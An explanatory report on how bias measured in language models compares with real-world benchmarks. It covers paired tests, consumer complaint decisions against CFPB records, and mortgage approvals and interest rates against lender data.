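# Comparing Measured Bias in Language Models with Real-World Outcome Data

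## What does it mean to compare a model's bias with real outcomes?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to write, classify and answer questions. Banks, employers and public agencies can use one for decisions about people, such as which complaints deserve a refund, who gets an interview and which loans look safe. Bias here usually means that a model gives systematically different outputs for different groups of people. Researchers have built many tests for it, most of which only compare a model's outputs with one another.

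To compare a model's bias with real outcomes, a researcher first measures the gap between groups in the model's outputs, called the internal disparity. The researcher then compares it with a real-world benchmark, which is a gap or rate from the world, such as the difference between the rates at which lenders reject Black and white applicants. This comparison is called calibration, and it is done so that readers can judge whether the internal disparity is large or small.

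### The paired test

The usual way to obtain an internal disparity is a paired test, which shows a model two versions of one case that differ only in a signal of group membership. Take an invented mortgage application. The applicant earns $90,000 a year, has a credit score of 690 and wants to borrow $280,000 towards a $350,000 house. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats Black and white applicants alike would proceed roughly like this:

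1. Make two copies of the application, one in the name of Allison Baker and one in the name of Ebony Baker. Every other word and number stays the same.
2. Give each copy to the model in a separate conversation, with identical instructions, so that the model never sees the two side by side.
3. Write down both decisions. If the model approves Allison and rejects Ebony, only the first name or chance can explain it. (Chance matters, because many models answer the same question differently on different runs.)
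4. Repeat with many other applications and names, then subtract one approval rate from the other.

Suppose the auditor does this with 2,000 applications. The model approves 1,690 (84.5%) of the copies with white-sounding names and 1,630 (81.5%) of those with Black-sounding names. The internal disparity is 3 percentage points.

A first name is a proxy for race, but it may also suggest other things about a person. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a review of research methods, raised this concern about experiments with job applications, where a distinctive name may also suggest social class.

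The 3 points are also a net figure. The model might have approved only the white-named copy in 100 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 40. Then 140 applications would have received two different answers, but the gap would reflect only the difference of 60. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found a similar pattern in real consumer complaints that language models had rewritten in the styles of different social groups. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system, Jev, awarded money at rates that differed by at most half a percentage point between groups, yet they made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. *PowerBench* (2026), which uses paired prompts to study when models refuse requests that would shift power, therefore reports both a signed and an unsigned bias for each model. Unsigned measures need care because chance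 alone pushes them above zero. When *PowerBench* compares refusals across eight languages, it shuffles each model's answers among the languages 5,000 times to estimate the spread that chance would produce.

Researchers used paired tests on people long before they used them on software. *All Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Freiberg and colleagues, 2002) describes about 250 of these tests at mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. Each test paired a white tester with a Black or Hispanic tester who had nearly identical finances on paper but was always slightly better qualified. In most visits, lenders treated the two testers equally, or the differences favoured each side equally often, but in both cities some kinds of treatment systematically favoured the white testers. In one pair, the same loan officer estimated that the white tester would qualify for a $332,500 loan and the Black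 tester for $237,500.

Human testers never match perfectly, and the National Research Council notes that somebody else may take the job or apartment between their visits. Researchers can give a model the same file twice within seconds, so testing a model is the cleaner experiment in this respect.

### Why the gap needs an outside yardstick

The 3-point gap does not show whether applicants would fare more equally under the model than under the loan officers it might replace. The paired test did not include loan officers, who might favour white applicants by 8 points, by 1, or not at all when reading the same files. The test also does not measure whether the people the model approves go on to repay their loans.

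One shortcut for choosing a model is to run several through a standard bias test, without involving people, and pick the one with the lowest score. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether this works for one much-studied bias, the link between gender and occupation. Their standard test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measures the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his", "boy") or female. They used 40 occupations, 20 with mostly male workforces and 20 with mostly female ones.

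They then set the models three longer tasks, closer to what people use them for:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job
- a user persona, which is a sketch of a fictional customer for product designers
- a short paragraph about a person with that job, for someone learning English

The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts for each task and occupation and counted how many were about men and how many about women. They call such tests RUTEd evaluations, short for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

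Three metrics turn the results into scores. Let m be the probability of a male result for an occupation and f the probability of a female one. Neutrality is the average of |m − f| over all occupations, so it is zero only if m equals f for every occupation. Skew is the average of m − f, with the sign kept. The stereotype score is the average probability of an occupation's majority gender minus that of the other gender. The choice of metric matters a good deal because a model that always picked the majority gender for each occupation on the balanced list, making every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, would have a skew of zero but the worst possible score on the other two metrics.

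Lum and colleagues tested nine models on the longer tasks: three sizes of Llama-2, four of Flan-PaLM, a GPT-4 preview and Mixtral-8x7B. They compared the results with the standard test for only seven, because they could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral. They calculated a rank correlation for each combination of three metrics and three tasks, where 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. The nine correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The least biased model on the standard test was not the least biased on the longer task in any of the nine comparisons. A random pick among seven models would be right about one time in seven, so the standard test did no better than chance. The longer tasks also barely predicted one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

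Seven models are few for a rank correlation, so a moderate relationship could have been missed. The models are also old, from early 2024 or before. There is some contrary evidence. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias in four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families with and without task instructions, and found correlations of at least 0.94 between the two conditions. But they correlated occupations within each model, on one short task that asks which of two workers a pronoun refers to. Their result means that a model which links nurses with women still does so when given instructions, but not that the model with the best pronoun score will write the most balanced bedtime stories.

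Lum and colleagues used no outcome records, so extending their findings to real-world outcomes is an inference, though it seems a fair one. If a score on a short test does not predict how the same model behaves in a slightly longer task, it is a weak basis for any claim about what happens to borrowers or job seekers. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes audits for putting experimental control ahead of realistic use. A researcher who wants to know how much a disparity matters has to test the model on the actual decision, then find out how that decision turns out without the model.

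### Four kinds of real-world benchmark

Recorded decisions are the most obvious source of outcome data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, for example, requires American lenders to report most mortgage applications, their outcomes and the applicants' race. Such records cover very large numbers of real people, and they suit a model that decides the same kind of case. But they don't establish what the right decision was. Priest points out that the company responses in the complaint database are the firms' own reports, and that nobody has ruled on whether a remedy was due. Records may also carry label bias, which is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups.

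Field experiments are the real-world studies most similar to a paired test on a model, because they also change the signal and hold the rest fixed. In the best-known design, researchers randomly assign Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés, send them to employers and count the callbacks. An auditor can show a model similar résumés and compare the results directly. But a résumé experiment ends at the callback, before anyone gets a job, and Turner and colleagues tested only inquiries that come before a formal application, so their study has no approval rate to compare with a model's. The National Research Council also reports an objection from the economist James Heckman and colleagues that discrimination at a randomly chosen firm may differ from what the average applicant meets in the market.

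Population statistics, such as the share of nurses who are women, can be compared with the people a model invents in stories or personas, but they cannot be used to calibrate a gap in loan approvals, which is not a share of any workforce. It is also unclear whether a model should match them. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the gender leanings of Llama 3 8B mirrored stereotypes that their test set draws from US labour statistics, but they still counted the skew as a bias to correct because, in their view, groups should come out equal.

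Later results, such as missed payments, help show whether a decision was a good one. Outcome tests look for discrimination by comparing these results across groups of approved people. The tests are better suited to a model's predictions of risk than to its approval gap. They also have the problem of selective labels, because a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan.

Later results also use "calibration" in a second sense, to describe how well a model's forecast probabilities match what happens. If a model gives each of 500 borrowers a 20% chance of missing payments, and about 100 of them do, its probabilities are well calibrated at that level. Good calibration in this sense doesn't imply a small internal disparity, or the reverse. A model that gave every applicant a 50% chance of default would treat Allison and Ebony identically, but its forecasts would be useless. Another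 model could use names as a clue to risks missing from the file and forecast accurately for both groups on average, yet give different answers for two files that differ only in the name.

### Raw gaps and adjusted gaps

When calibration goes wrong, it is usually because of what the benchmark contains. A paired test estimates the effect of a group signal with everything else equal, but in records the raw gap between two groups mixes any effect of group membership with differences in income, debt, credit history and other factors. An adjusted gap is what remains after a researcher accounts for those other factors, as far as the records include them.

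A raw gap between groups can be much larger than the gap that remains after accounting for other factors. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly 9 million American applications from 2018 and 2019, using confidential records that include credit scores. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, a rate 9 percentage points higher than for white applicants. The gap fell to 4.3 points after accounting for the recommendations of automated underwriting software, which has no access to applicants' race, and to 2 points after also accounting for credit score, debt, loan size, income, lender and location.

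An adjusted gap depends on which factors it adjusts for. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) uses public records that omit credit scores. In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black and 12.1% of white applicants for home-purchase loans, a raw gap of about 15 points. In the paper's analysis of the 2018–2024 records, 7.8 points remained after adjustment. This study and the one that found an adjusted gap of 2 points cover different years and loans, so credit scores may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, calibrating a model against the "adjusted gap" would give very different results depending on which study was used.

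Even the 2-point gap may overstate unequal treatment by lenders. Bhutta and colleagues found that underwriting software that does not use race was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics, so the records must be missing some relevant facts. The gap may also understate discrimination. If an employer turns someone away because of race and that person then falls behind on a credit card, a mortgage lender will see the damaged credit score as an ordinary risk factor, and adjusting for it hides the earlier discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) separates the direct effect of group identity on a decision from its indirect effect through other decisions. *Discrimination In Multi-Phase Systems*, a study of child protection, warns that raw gaps can overstate or understate discrimination and that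 adjustment can add a bias of its own.

The invented audit can illustrate how this affects a calibration if we suppose that its 2,000 applications came from one lender. Of the 1,000 white applicants, 800 have high credit scores, as do 500 of the 1,000 Black applicants. The table gives approval rates for the lender's real decisions and for the model, assuming the model reacts to the real applicants' names as it did to the test names.

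| Applicants | Lender, white | Lender, Black | Model, white | Model, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit score | 95% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Low credit score | 65% | 64% | 65% | 62% |
| All | 89% | 79% | 89% | 77% |

The lender's raw gap is 10 points. The adjusted gap, measured within each credit band, is 1 point; the other 9 points arise because a larger share of Black applicants have low credit scores. The model's 3-point gap in the paired test is less than a third of the raw gap but three times the adjusted gap. Using correct figures, a vendor could claim that the model cuts inequality by 70%, and a critic could claim that it triples discrimination.

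The critic's comparison is better because the paired test and the adjusted gap both try to hold the applicant's finances fixed. The vendor compares a figure that excludes credit-score differences with one that includes them. To use the raw gap properly, the vendor would have to run the model on the real applications and compare the model's raw gap (12 points, in the last row of the table) with the lender's 10.

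## How do model decisions on consumer complaints compare with complaint records?

Consumer complaints are a convenient first case because one public file holds both the text a model would read and the outcome the customer got. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, takes complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus, forwards them to the companies, and publishes what the companies report back. Priest used complaints from this file to test three decision systems. The file is a weaker real-world benchmark than it looks, partly because the companies report the outcomes themselves.

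### What companies report and what the file leaves out

A company has 15 days to answer a complaint, or 60 if it needs longer, and it picks the label for its own answer. "Closed with monetary relief" means the company reports giving the customer money. "Closed with non-monetary relief" covers actions such as correcting a credit report or stopping unwanted calls. "Closed with explanation" means the company replied in writing but gave no relief.

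Nobody outside the company decides whether a complaint was justified. The CFPB does check whether the company's label matches its written response, as the CFPB's inspector general had recommended (Federal Reserve OIG, 2015). The labels generally match, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). When they don't, the company has usually chosen "explanation" even though the customer got relief, so the complaint records probably undercount relief slightly.

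*NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023) defines every complaint that closed with relief as "meritorious" and trains classifiers on that definition to help decide who should get relief. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) predicts monetary relief from the complaint's text, the company's name and the customer's state. This is a sensible way to forecast what a company will do, but the company's name has no bearing on whether a complaint deserves relief, so a model that uses it is partly learning how that company tends to respond to complaints.

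The public file also omits race, sex, income and education, so Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, had to work with ZIP codes (sometimes only the first three digits) and markers for older people and military families. The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Database* page warns that the complaints are not a statistical sample, and the database excludes those that the agency refers to other regulators, such as complaints about banks with less than $10 billion in assets. A company can also keep a complaint out of the file by reporting that it suspects fraud. Companies did this about 469,800 times in 2025, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those cases.

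The people who file have changed too. The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, when 88% concerned credit reporting. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system.

Most complaints in the file have no text. The CFPB began publishing customers' own accounts in 2015, with their consent and after removing identifying details, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). Cobalt Intelligence, a data company, found that about 22% of the 17.2 million complaints in the file in August 2026 included such an account. That month the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the accounts, calling them unverified and one-sided. Researchers can still use the older accounts, which the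 CFPB is moving to its public records reading room.

### Thirty-six versions of one complaint

Priest had two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, rewrite a sample from a pool of 20,000 English-language complaints in 36 styles. Each style combines an age (young or old), a place (urban, suburban or rural), an education (high school or college) and a socioeconomic status (low, middle or high). Priest told the models to keep every fact, allegation and request and to change only vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. In an invented example, "The bank charged me a $35 overdraft fee on March 3 although my balance was sufficient" might become "They hit me with a $35 overdraft fee March 3 and I had the money in there." The study is a paired test with 36 versions of each complaint, using writing style as a proxy for demographic group.

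Priest used a first batch of 2,000 complaints for exploration, then preregistered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 72,000 letters rewritten from 1,000 new complaints.

Three systems chose among no action, non-monetary action and a monetary remedy. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini returned a single label for each letter. Each judged only the letters it had rewritten, so a difference between the two may come from the rewriting as much as from the judging. Jev, from TypeSafe, returned a probability for each of the three options and judged both sets of letters. The two GPT models are small and had stronger successors by the time of the study, so the results may not carry over to the best models of late 2026.

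The prompt also gave the systems a base rate for each outcome: 65.6% no action, 31.8% non-monetary action and 2.6% monetary remedy. Priest derived these shares from the companies' labels, but the prompt presents them as what banks "typically find" and attributes the no-action cases to customer error, misunderstanding or the absence of any violation. A system that relies on this explanation will treat about two thirds of complainants as having had no case, although the records show only that companies reported giving them nothing.

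### Small gaps between groups

Letters written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, while urban, suburban and rural styles made no detectable difference. On the 1,000 held-out complaints, the largest gap in monetary remedies for any system was 0.47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83), between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini.

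Priest also expresses this gap as an adverse impact ratio, which is the less favoured group's rate divided by the more favoured group's. The ratio is 0.947, well above the 0.80 threshold that US regulators use as a rough screen for discrimination in hiring. Priest chose this threshold after seeing the results, and uses it to describe the size of the gap, not to test whether the gap matters.

The held-out result slightly understates GPT-4o-mini's gap between high-status and low-status styles. When Priest pooled the held-out complaints with the exploratory ones, for 3,000 in all, the gap was 0.84 points, with an interval that reaches 1.11. Both gaps are small, but the pooled figure is more precise.

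To see what the systems were responding to, Priest had Jev score every letter on 19 attributes and grouped them into delivery (such as grammar, politeness and vocabulary), structure (such as a clear order of events) and content (such as the evidence cited). On a scale where no action counts as 0 and a monetary remedy as 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap was 0.032. Delivery accounted for 0.014 of it, structure for 0.010 and content for 0.002. These are statistical associations, and Jev's scores are themselves a model's estimates, but they fit the idea that polished writing led to slightly better outcomes.

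GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied with the style of the letters even though it could not identify the supposed writers' groups. It labelled 96% of the letters as the work of a young person and 92% as the work of someone with a college education. An auditor therefore could not have ruled out different treatment of the groups by showing that the model was unable to guess them.

### Larger differences for individuals

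A customer sends only one letter, and may want to know whether wording the same facts differently would have changed the decision. GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. Jev did so 2.6% or 3.3% of the time, depending on whose rewrites it judged, when Priest set its threshold so that it paid out as often as the matching GPT model. Across all 36 styles, the monetary decision changed at least once for 14.6% of complaints under GPT-4o-mini and 22.9% under GPT-5-mini.

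The pairwise figures look low partly because most complaints get no money in any style. The size of the problem is clearer among letters that did get money. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of letters. In half of the 3.8% of pairs that were mismatched, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first letter got money and the second did not. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives about 22%, so a customer who got money from GPT-4o-mini would have had roughly a one in five chance of losing it by writing in another of the 36 styles. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives about 28%. Most of these reversals don't appear in the group gaps, which are net figures.

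Very little of the instability has to do with which group a style suggests. Priest could break it down most finely for Jev, whose probabilities reveal shifts that a single label hides. The variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy, among versions of the same complaint, divides roughly as follows:

- 47% depended on which model had done the rewriting.
- 39% belonged to the wording of a particular letter. This may include some effects of style that appeared with only one of the rewriting models.
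- 12% came from the order in which Jev saw the three options and from random noise.
- 1.6% came from effects of style that appeared with both rewriting models.

On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, the decision probabilities for two rewrites of a complaint differed by 0.091 on average when the rewrites were in the same style, one by each model, and by 0.092 when they were in different styles. If an auditor compares one college-style letter with one high-school-style letter and gets different decisions, the cause is therefore most likely wording, and two college-style letters would probably have produced different decisions too. Detecting a group effect requires averaging over many complaints.

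### Checking the facts

A system that ignored the complaints would also have no group gaps. Priest tested for that possibility by having GPT-4o-mini change the facts in 200 of the complaints while keeping their style. One edit strengthened the complaint by adding a specific, documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another weakened it by making the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary remedies was 91.5 percentage points higher for the strengthened complaints than for the weakened ones.

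On the three-step remedy scale, the effect of the added facts was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. The last ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5-mini's style gaps were tiny. These results show that the systems respond to the facts, but the test was easy to pass because the added sentences stated almost exactly the grounds for compensation given in the prompt. Real disputes are rarely so clear, and we can infer little from this test about how well the systems handle weak or conflicting evidence.

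The opposite worry is that the rewrites altered facts, which would make some of the changed decisions reasonable. Two models from outside the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared the rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both had caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits, but they agreed on which rewrites were faulty only slightly more often than chance, so the true error rate is uncertain.

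Priest then dropped every rewrite that either model had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions differed within 4.7% of the remaining pairs, down from 5.0%, so altered facts seem to explain little of its instability. Jev's rate fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but because there were so few complaints, the confidence interval also includes a much larger reduction.

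### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If style causes the gaps, removing differences in style should close them. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite, chronological style before the systems decided. On the remedy scale, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps in monetary remedies alone shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. The system remained almost as sensitive to the strengthened and weakened facts as before.

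The same treatment failed with Jev, turning its small preferences for older and college-educated styles into preferences of about the same size for younger and high-school styles. The standard rewrites kept some of the original vocabulary, so the letters were not fully uniform, but it is not clear why the preferences reversed. Anyone who adopts this remedy would need to repeat the audit with it in place.

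Rewriting complaints in a single standard style also did not clearly make decisions more stable for individual customers. Priest then tried three standard styles with a majority vote. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of pairs with different monetary decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance. These results make sense if wording is the main source of instability, because rewriting a complaint in a standard style changes its wording again.

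### Why the models paid out more often than the record

GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 8.6% of letters and GPT-5-mini for 11.4%. Both rates are far higher than the historical rate for companies given in the prompt, which was 2.6%. The prompt included this figure twice, once rounded to 3%. The table lists the models' rates alongside others from the complaint file.

| Decided by | Complaints | Share given money |
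|---|---|---|
| Companies | All, January 2014 to March 2020 (Haendler and Heimer) | 5.1% |
| Companies | Historical share stated in Priest's prompt | 2.6% |
| Companies | All, 2025 (CFPB) | under 1% |
| Companies | Credit cards, 2025 (CFPB) | 12% |
| Companies | Credit reporting, 2025 (CFPB) | 0.02% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its own rewrites | 8.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Its own rewrites | 11.4% |
| Jev, most likely remedy | GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 6.6% |
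| Jev, most likely remedy | GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 7.9% |

This difference doesn't prove that the models are too generous or that companies are too stingy, because nobody knows the correct rate. Companies pay monetary relief themselves, which gives them a reason to refuse justified claims. But to keep a good customer, they may also refund a fee they were entitled to charge.

The recorded rate also depends heavily on which complaints it covers. A sample with many credit card disputes will have a much higher rate than one with many complaints about credit reports, even if no company changes its behaviour. Priest's sample contains only complaints with published text that passed filters for language, length and duplication, so the overall historical share may not be the right comparison.

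Politics also seems to affect relief rates. Haendler and Heimer found that monetary relief dropped by about two percentage points just after the change of president in January 2017. More recently, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, calculated that the relief rate for people in Alabama fell from 49% to 35% after the CFPB's leadership changed. Rates this high presumably include both monetary and non-monetary relief. The mix of complaints was also changing, but the share of customers with a good case seems unlikely to have changed that fast.

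The models also had a different task from the companies. A company can look up the account and check what happened, but the models saw only the customer's side, and an unanswered allegation of a bank error will naturally look stronger than a contested one. The rewriting also affected how often money was awarded. Jev awarded it more often when GPT-5-mini had rewritten the complaints than when GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the same ones.

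The comparison shows only that telling these models a base rate did not make them reproduce it. The stated shares may still have made the models pay out less often, but Priest included them in every run, so we can't tell by how much. The half-point gaps between groups also come from models that paid out three or four times as often as in the stated record, and the gaps might be a different size at a lower payout rate.

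A more direct test would give a model the original complaints and compare its decision on each with the company's response. This would remove the differences in sampling and rewriting, but it would still measure agreement with companies rather than accuracy.

### Unequal relief in the companies' own decisions

The complaint file also has gaps between groups. Haendler and Heimer matched each complaint's ZIP code to the median income and the Black share of the population in the surrounding county. Complaints from the poorest fifth of areas ended in monetary relief 4.21% of the time, compared with 6.26% for the richest fifth. The rate was 3.95% in areas with the highest Black share of the population and 5.92% in those with the lowest. In both comparisons, complaints from the disadvantaged areas were about a third less likely to end in monetary relief, although each fifth filed roughly the same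 number of complaints.

These raw gaps of about 2 points are more than four times GPT-4o-mini's largest gap on the held-out complaints. But people in poorer areas file more of the complaints about credit reporting and debt collection, where companies hardly ever pay, while people in richer areas file more of those about credit cards.

Haendler and Heimer illustrate the effect with two areas whose incomes lie two standard deviations below and above the average. Their estimates imply a gap between such areas of about 2.4 points before accounting for the product or the company, and between 0.4 and 0.8 points afterwards. The model's decisions look far more even than the companies' when compared with the raw gap, but about the same when compared with the adjusted gap.

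However, neither comparison is sound. The adjusted gap still compares different people with different problems, and it describes areas, so it may not hold for the individuals who live in them. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), which analyses 113,424 of these complaints, describes the basic difficulty that minority customers may get worse treatment from financial institutions and may also write about different topics.

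The cause of the recorded gap also complicates the comparison. In their 2021 paper, Haendler and Heimer found that people in richer and poorer areas wrote complaints of similar length and readability and were about equally likely to mention refunds. They gave more weight to politics as an explanation. The gap between areas with the smallest and largest shares of Black residents was 0.6 percentage points under President Obama (6.41% against 5.77%) and 2.5 points under President Trump (5.54% against 3.04%). They suggested that companies expected a more lenient regulator and cut back most on the customers with the least bargaining power, though they had no direct evidence for this.

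However, in a later paper, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) found little sign that differences between companies explain who gets paid. They used confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints, in which successful customers received $1,470 on average. Customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and send supporting documents, and companies responded to these features of their complaints. When the CFPB reviewed companies' answers more closely, relief increased, but these same customers gained most.

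If the later explanation is right, much of the recorded gap comes from what people put in their complaints. Priest's experiment holds that content fixed, since its rewriting instructions forbid any change to the evidence, the alleged error or the demand for money. A model could therefore show no gap in Priest's test and still pay richer customers more often in practice, because they ask for more and document more in their letters. Some of that difference would be defensible, since documents are a good reason to pay a claim, but knowing to ask for a refund is a much weaker reason.

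As with the mortgage example, it is sounder to compare the model's raw gap with the companies' raw gap on the same original complaints. The published texts would be enough to compare the gaps by neighbourhood income. Comparing them by race would be harder, because the researcher would have to guess each customer's race from the limited information in the file.

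## Do language models treat mortgage applicants more unequally than lenders do?

Unlike the complaint file, mortgage records include the race of most applicants, so a researcher can take a real application, change the applicant's race and ask a language model for a decision. The results depend heavily on how the prompt signals race. When the prompt stated race outright, a leading model of 2024 recommended much higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar finances, a gap that lenders' own rates did not clearly show. The model's gap between similar borrowers was about as small as the lenders' when the prompt left race out.

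### What lenders report and what the public can see

Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975. Since an amendment in 1989, lenders have had to report the race, sex and income of people who apply for mortgages, including those they turn down. One official purpose of the data is to help identify possible discrimination. According to *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, the public file since 2018 has also included the reasons for each denial, the interest rates on completed loans and two common measures of risk. These are the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the price of the home.

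To protect applicants' privacy, the CFPB does not publish all the mortgage data that lenders report. Under its *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), it removes credit scores, the results of automated underwriting software, property addresses, and the dates of applications and decisions. It also makes some of the remaining figures less precise. A loan of $283,000 appears as $285,000, and a debt-to-income ratio of 33% appears only as a range from 30% to just under 36%.

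The biggest problem with the public data is that it lacks credit scores. Researchers who have only this data can't tell how much of a denial gap credit scores explain, or show a model everything the lender saw. One of the two main audits used made-up credit scores in its applications, and the other left them out.

Even the overall denial rate depends on which applications are counted. NCRC (2026), a fair-lending advocacy group, reports that lenders denied about 7% of home purchase applications in 2025. García and Garriga found a much higher rate, 12.1%, for white applicants alone in 2024, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of applications.

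### One application in six versions

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024; last revised August 2025) used 1,000 real applications from the 2022 records, all for conventional 30-year mortgages on the applicant's main home. The researchers varied the credit score (640, 715 or 790) and labelled the applicant either Black or white, creating six versions of each application and 6,000 prompts in all.

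Their main model was GPT-4 Turbo, which they tested in April 2024. Each response had to include a decision on whether to approve the loan and an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps.

GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of those labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

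The gaps were larger for riskier applications. For applications with a credit score of 654, Bowen and colleagues estimate an approval gap of 13.3 points and a rate gap of 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

In another run, the researchers included applications that didn't mention race, which show whether the model favoured white applicants or penalized Black ones. It mostly penalized Black applicants. Adding the label "White" raised the approval rate by 0.8 percentage points, while "Black" lowered it by 7.7. "Hispanic" lowered it by 1.2 points and raised the recommended interest rate by 12 basis points. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

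They also put the same 6,000 prompts to seven other models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | White applications approved | Black applications approved | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 97% | 96% | 19 |
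| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 99% | 99% | 24 |

Every model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gaps ranged from zero to 32 percentage points. The Llama models approved nearly everyone, so their approval gaps could only be small. Newer or larger models were not consistently fairer. GPT-4 Turbo had a much larger gap than the older GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus had a larger one than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

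Claude 3 Opus also failed to give a usable answer for about a quarter of the applications labelled Black, even after up to ten attempts, though it answered nearly all of those labelled white. The approval rates exclude these cases, but an applicant who can't get a decision is also worse off.

GPT-4 Turbo's gaps also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the main experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. Each approval gap has a standard error of about half a point, so the increase in that gap is far larger than sampling error would suggest. The researchers suggest that the model may have changed. A lender's audit of the system from April would have been out of date by July.

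### Converting the gap into credit-score points

Bowen and colleagues convert the gaps into credit-score points, a scale that means more to lenders, by dividing the effect of the label "Black" by the effect of one point. For GPT-4 Turbo, labelling an applicant Black had the same effect on approval as lowering their credit score by about 120 points, and the same effect on the interest rate as lowering it by about 30. The averages across the models they tested were 52 points for approval and 22 for interest rates.

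The approval figure is less reliable than the interest-rate figure. Credit scores had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's loan approvals, and dividing by a small effect gives a large result. The 120-point estimate also uses the average effect for both races. For white applicants alone, a 61-point rise in credit score increased approval by only 1.9 percentage points, which would make the racial gap worth about 270 credit-score points, although the scores in the experiment spanned only 150. The interest-rate figure is between 30 and 35 points whether it is calculated for both races or for white applicants alone.

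The interest-rate figure also allows a comparison with human decisions. Bowen and colleagues cite a study of American car loans by Butler, Mayer and Weston, whose estimates imply that minority borrowers paid as much as white borrowers with credit scores 37 points lower. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was about as unequal as those car lenders when the prompt stated race. Mortgage lenders may set prices more evenly than car lenders, however.

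### Names instead of labels

US lenders collect data on race but are not allowed to use it in their decisions, so they have little reason to include it in a prompt. They are much more likely to include names and addresses. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the race label with names that more than 80% of respondents in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white.

When the researchers used names to signal applicants' race, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap to 10 basis points. When they instead varied the city, using those with the highest and lowest Black population shares in each state, the rate gap was 6 basis points and there was no clear approval gap.

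The best lender figure to compare these with is the adjusted gap of 2 points that Bhutta and colleagues found in confidential mortgage records, because it accounts for credit scores, which the model was also given. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was about four times the lenders' when race was stated and slightly smaller than theirs when names were used instead, though the 95% confidence interval for the names result (about 0.3 to 2.3 points) includes the lenders' figure. This comparison doesn't show how much of the lenders' gap is discrimination.

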